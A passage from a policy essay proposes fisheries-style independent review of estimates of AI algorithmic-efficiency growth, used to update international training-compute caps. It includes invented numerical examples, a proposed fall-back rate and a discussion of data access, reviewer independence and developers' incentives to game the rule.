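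They should also state whether developers may learn from existing models. The frontier rate would normally apply to a cap meant to stop anyone from passing today's best models. But Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded their proposed limit by mid-2025. If developers can still distil those models into smaller ones, the faster catch-up rate may apply even to such a cap.

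Erben and colleagues advise using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability, which becomes harder as algorithms improve. A regulator could do that without estimating g, by ranking models by training compute and setting the threshold just below the twentieth. This suits a law that gives extra duties to the developers of leading models, but not a prohibition, because there will always be a top twenty, whether or not those models are dangerous. The regulator therefore has to decide what the threshold is for before it commissions a review.

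Even a perfect estimate of g would not show where the cap should start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a prohibition threshold. The four thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a difference equal to more than six years of progress if g is 3. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) says that new threats could justify lowering a threshold, and better defences against them could justify raising it. The panel should leave these decisions to governments, just as SEDAR's panels may not discuss catches.

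The regulator would draft the terms of the review, and developers and outside researchers could comment on them but not approve them. One question should invite reviewers to raise any problem that the other questions miss.

### The data and the competing models

At the data stage, a working group would list each model's release date, training compute and test scores, with a margin of error for each figure. Erben and colleagues describe estimating training compute either from the hardware or from the size of the model and its training text. They list agreement between the two estimates as a possible check on a developer's declaration.

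In an invented example, a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed on average, so the total is about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer reports 8 × 10^12 units of training text (D) for a model with 2 × 10^11 parameters (N). The formula 6 × N × D gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close enough to the total from the chips. If the developer had reported only half the text, the formula would give 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the gap between the two estimates would be a reason for an audit.

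The group could also use developers' forecasts. The European Commission is considering combining these forecasts, including those of algorithmic efficiency, across the industry, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. Forecasts might warn the analysts of a change not yet visible in released models. But developers would know that a high forecast could lead to a lower cap, so the analysts should not fit their models to the forecasts.

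The analysts would have to submit at least two types of model, because similar models can share a mistake. One could be fitted to published test scores and another based on retraining with old and new methods. A separate team would write its own code for the model that sets the cap, to catch programming errors like the one in the cod forecast.

### The panel and the decision on use

An outside panel would examine the models in open session where possible. It could ask for additional runs but could not build its own model, because the cap would then be based on a model that nobody had reviewed. If the analysts could not correct a fault in time, the panel would describe the necessary repairs in writing. The panel would aim for consensus. Bommasani describes how the IPCC uses standard terms for degrees of uncertainty and attaches dissenting comments, and both practices would help here.

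Extra runs could be expensive. A fisheries analyst can change natural mortality and refit the model on an ordinary computer, but a reviewer of g may want the analysts to train new AI models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. The panel could reasonably ask for several runs of that size. A run at 10^25 FLOP would take a thousand times as much computation, so the panel would need a budget for extra runs and would still have to judge an extrapolation from smaller runs to larger ones.

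A separate committee would then decide whether the accepted estimate was good enough to set the cap, and would choose the safety margin. In US fisheries, a council's scientific committee similarly decides whether to use a reviewed assessment. Because the committee would make these decisions, the panel could accept a model as sound research without endorsing its use for a prohibition.

If the committee approved the method, the analysts would record it in a document like the ICES stock annex, with the data sources, the code, the formula and the changes they could make without a new review. Each year they would add new models and recalculate the cap.

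The treaty itself needs to specify the fall-back rate. Under the rules drafted by Scher and colleagues, an urgent change lapses if the council does not approve it, so a single veto brings back the old threshold, which grows weaker every year. With a rate set in advance, the cap still falls if the council deadlocks.

### Translating the tests

Most of the reviewers' tests for stock assessments have a workable equivalent.

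| Test in fisheries | Equivalent for algorithmic efficiency | What a failure might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the fit from other values | The same | The data can't separate computation from better methods |
| Predict a survey that the analysts held back | Predict the scores of held-back models from their date and training compute | The model fits noise, or the rate has changed |
| Drop recent years | Re-estimate g for the same past year with less data | Developers disclosed important results late |
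| Leave out a survey | Leave out each test suite and each developer in turn | One suite or developer determines the result |
| Fit the model to an invented stock | Fit it to artificial data with a known g | The method can't recover the right answer |

Dropping recent years of data could reveal a one-way bias. The least computation known to have reached a given score by a given date can only fall as developers disclose more, unless somebody corrects an earlier figure upwards. If a developer reveals in 2031 that it had matched a record score in 2029 with half the computation of the known record, the efficiency estimate for 2029 doubles. First estimates of efficiency gains will therefore tend to be too low, and the cap too high. Analysts could measure how much past estimates rose after late disclosures and correct new ones for it, as fisheries scientists do when a stock assessment shows a moderate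 retrospective pattern.

The regulator should vary the test suites because efficiency improves faster on some tasks, such as mathematics, than on others. It should also keep some tests private, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

Predicting the scores of held-back AI models has the same weakness as predicting a fish survey. In an invented example, training compute for the best AI models grows fivefold a year, and their scores rise by six points a year. Three versions of the analysts' model divide those six points differently between compute and better methods.

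| Invented example | g = 11 | g = 5 | g = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from five times the computation | 2.4 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| Gain from a year of better methods | 3.6 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| Predicted gain per year | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| Cap in January 2030 | 8 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 |

If a year of better methods adds as many points as a fivefold increase in computation, g is 5. If it adds half as many, g is the square root of 5, or about 2.2. All three versions predict the best models' scores equally well as long as computation keeps growing fivefold a year, but the highest cap is 25 times the lowest.

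A binding cap would help show which version is right, because computation would stop growing. If the cap stayed at one level, the best permitted model would gain 3.6, 3 or 2 points a year, depending on the version. If the regulator lowered the cap fivefold each year and g was 5, the best permitted score would not change. A steady rise would show that the cap was falling too slowly. These yearly scores would give the regulator something like an annual fish survey, provided somebody trained a model at the cap each year with the best available methods.

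### An invented review

The analysts propose g = 5 for the invented treaty, which would lower the cap from 10^25 to 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Their model predicts held-back scores well, and leaving out any one test suite makes little difference. A reviewer notices that the analysts used a single family of models to estimate the gain from extra computation, and the panel asks for the same calculation with other families.

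The new runs give gains of 2.4 to 4 points for a fivefold increase in computation, so g could be from 2.2 to 11. The panel also asks for a comparison of older and newer models trained with similar amounts of computation. The newer ones score 1.5 to 4 points higher for each year between them. This range is wide because developers differ so much in efficiency.

The panel accepts that efficiency is rising. If it were not, extra computation would have to explain all six points of the yearly gain, and it did not come close in any family. But the panel rejects g = 5 as the basis for a cap because it has no good reason to prefer one family to another. The Pacific council's scientific committee made a similar decision on sanddab when it accepted the assessment for judging the state of the stock but not for setting the catch limit.

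The treaty's fall-back is the lowest rate the panel considers defensible. With g = 2.2, the two-year adjustment is a factor of 5 and the cap becomes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The table's last three columns show the effective compute available at each cap, as a multiple of what governments intended in 2028.

| Invented review: basis for the cap | Cap (FLOP) | If g is really 2.2 | If g is really 5 | If g is really 11 |
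|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10^25 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Fall-back: lowest defensible rate | 2 × 10^24 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Analysts' proposal | 4 × 10^23 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Highest defensible rate | 8 × 10^22 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 |

The fall-back is five times as strict as leaving the cap alone, but still five times too loose if the analysts were right. It uses only the part of the result that the panel accepted, so developers would find it hard to argue that the evidence doesn't support it. But it also gives them a reason to hope for a rejection and to withhold data that would show faster progress.

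A treaty could instead use the highest defensible rate. Developers would then want the panel to have better data, because a more precise estimate could only raise the cap. But the treaty might also ban a good deal of harmless training. The lowest rate seems adequate for a rule that only requires developers to notify a regulator or test their models. The highest rate is easier to defend if governments believe that a model above the cap could cause a catastrophe. Governments should choose between the two rates before the review, when nobody knows which developers will gain.

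The fall-back would also produce evidence for the next review. If the regulator kept lowering the cap by a factor of 2.2 a year, the best permitted score would stay level for g = 2.2, rise by 1.5 points a year for g = 5, and rise by 2.4 points a year for g = 11.

### Where the precedent is weakest

Fish stocks usually change much more slowly than algorithms. Over the four years that normally separate ICES benchmarks, efficiency would grow 81-fold if g is 3 and 1,296-fold if g is 6. Even during a one-year review, it would grow three- to sixfold. Data three years out of date, like those in the red snapper assessment, would make a compute cap 27 to 216 times too loose.

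The best reply is to keep the full review for the method and update the cap every year, or even every quarter. If g is 3, a quarterly update lowers the cap by 24%. Updates would limit the error even if the approved method was wrong. If the method gives a g of 3 each year when the true rate is 6, the cap is 16 times too high after four years, compared with 1,296 times if nobody had changed it. That is still a large error, so the written method should require an early review when the scores of new models differ from the predictions by more than a stated amount. The mackerel repair suggests that a short review of a narrow question is possible.

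#### Access to the data

Developers hold the key data and publish little of it. Erben and colleagues found that, of the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute use. They based much of their advice on limited data and informal conversations with company employees. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the regimes it examined rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

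Fisheries review is of limited help here, because SEDAR's panels may not see confidential data. By contrast, the draft by Scher and colleagues would give the technical body supervised access to the training code and data before any run above 10^22 FLOP, with a log of who looked at them. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data out of the facility. Scher and colleagues expect this monitoring to help the body keep up with algorithmic progress. A few reviewers could work under the same conditions and publish their conclusions without the underlying records.

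Confidentiality would weaken the review because outsiders could not repeat the calculations, though a second team with the same access could. Some secrecy would still be necessary, because developers outside the treaty could use a public report on which new methods saved the most computation to train a dangerous model on fewer chips.

#### Finding independent reviewers

Many people who understand large training runs work, or hope to work, for the companies that a cap would restrict. Bommasani acknowledges that industry has a large presence at NeurIPS, including in its leadership and funding, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. Such rules may be enough for a general statement of consensus, but a panel whose verdict could stop a company's next training run needs more independence from industry.

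A contractor could choose the reviewers, as one does for the Center for Independent Experts, and publish each reviewer's report. It could also recruit more widely than a conference does, because much of the work is separating the effects of two causes that changed together, which economists, statisticians and stock assessment scientists do regularly. A panel of five might include two people with experience of large training runs and three from other fields. The contractor would still depend on the regulator for its fee, so an international treaty might need a contractor that no single government pays.

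#### Developers can respond to the rule

AI developers, unlike fish, can change their behaviour to influence the limit. A developer that expects new results to lower the cap can delay publishing them until after the review. It can also train a model to score poorly on the regulator's tests. A company with a large lead might instead exaggerate the rate of progress, hoping that a lower cap will stop its rivals from catching up.

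Fishers also respond to rules, which narrows this difference. Crews may misreport catches, and boat owners can fit better gear if managers limit days at sea. The analysts could run their model with and without an allowance for undisclosed efficiency gains, just as ICES asks for several catch histories when landings are doubtful. Regulators could also require disclosure on fixed dates, audit a random sample of training runs and protect employees who report false figures. These measures would make deception riskier, but they would not reveal a method that a developer had invented but not yet used in a reportable run.

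#### Capability has no unit

A tonne of fish means the same thing in every assessment, but the meaning of a score of 65 on a capability index depends on which tests the index includes. An estimate of g can partly avoid this problem because it uses the ratio of the computation two models needed to reach the same score. Analysts need to know only that the scores are equal, so stretching the scale to turn 65 into 80 would not change the ratio.

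But this works only for a single ranking of models. A new method may save much computation on mathematics and very little on biology, so g depends on the mixture of tests. Linking test suites also assumes a particular relationship between scores and computation, and stretching the scale can make that assumption false. The terms of reference should therefore name the suites and their versions. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a broad range of tests because a narrow one could miss unknown dangers. A reasonable compromise is to set the cap from a broad suite and separately calculate g for the abilities that worry governments most, such as help with biological weapons. If the specialised figure is much higher, the committee can use it instead.

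### What a certificate would mean

A panel could certify that a method is fit for a stated use until a stated date. It could not certify that g is 5, just as a fisheries panel cannot certify that a stock contains 50,000 tonnes.

For the invented treaty, a favourable certificate might approve the method, from January to December 2030, for lowering the prohibition threshold. It would name the test suites and the kinds of computation that the estimate covers, and give the range of training runs that support it, for example 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. It would list the uses that the panel did not approve, such as predicting when a particular dangerous capability will appear. It would also set conditions for ending the approval early, such as a permitted model scoring more than two points above the prediction or the discovery that a developer had concealed a major run.

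Regulators would mislead people if they called such a method "scientifically validated" without stating the conditions. In the invented review, all three versions predicted the scores equally well, but at most one had the right g. A court or a government that objects to the cap should be able to see which of the cap's assumptions the panel tested and which it accepted for lack of anything better.

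The expiry date would also prevent a method from staying in use merely because nobody had found time to review it. If no new certificate had been issued by the December date, the treaty's fall-back rate would apply from 1 January, and the developers would know that rate in advance.
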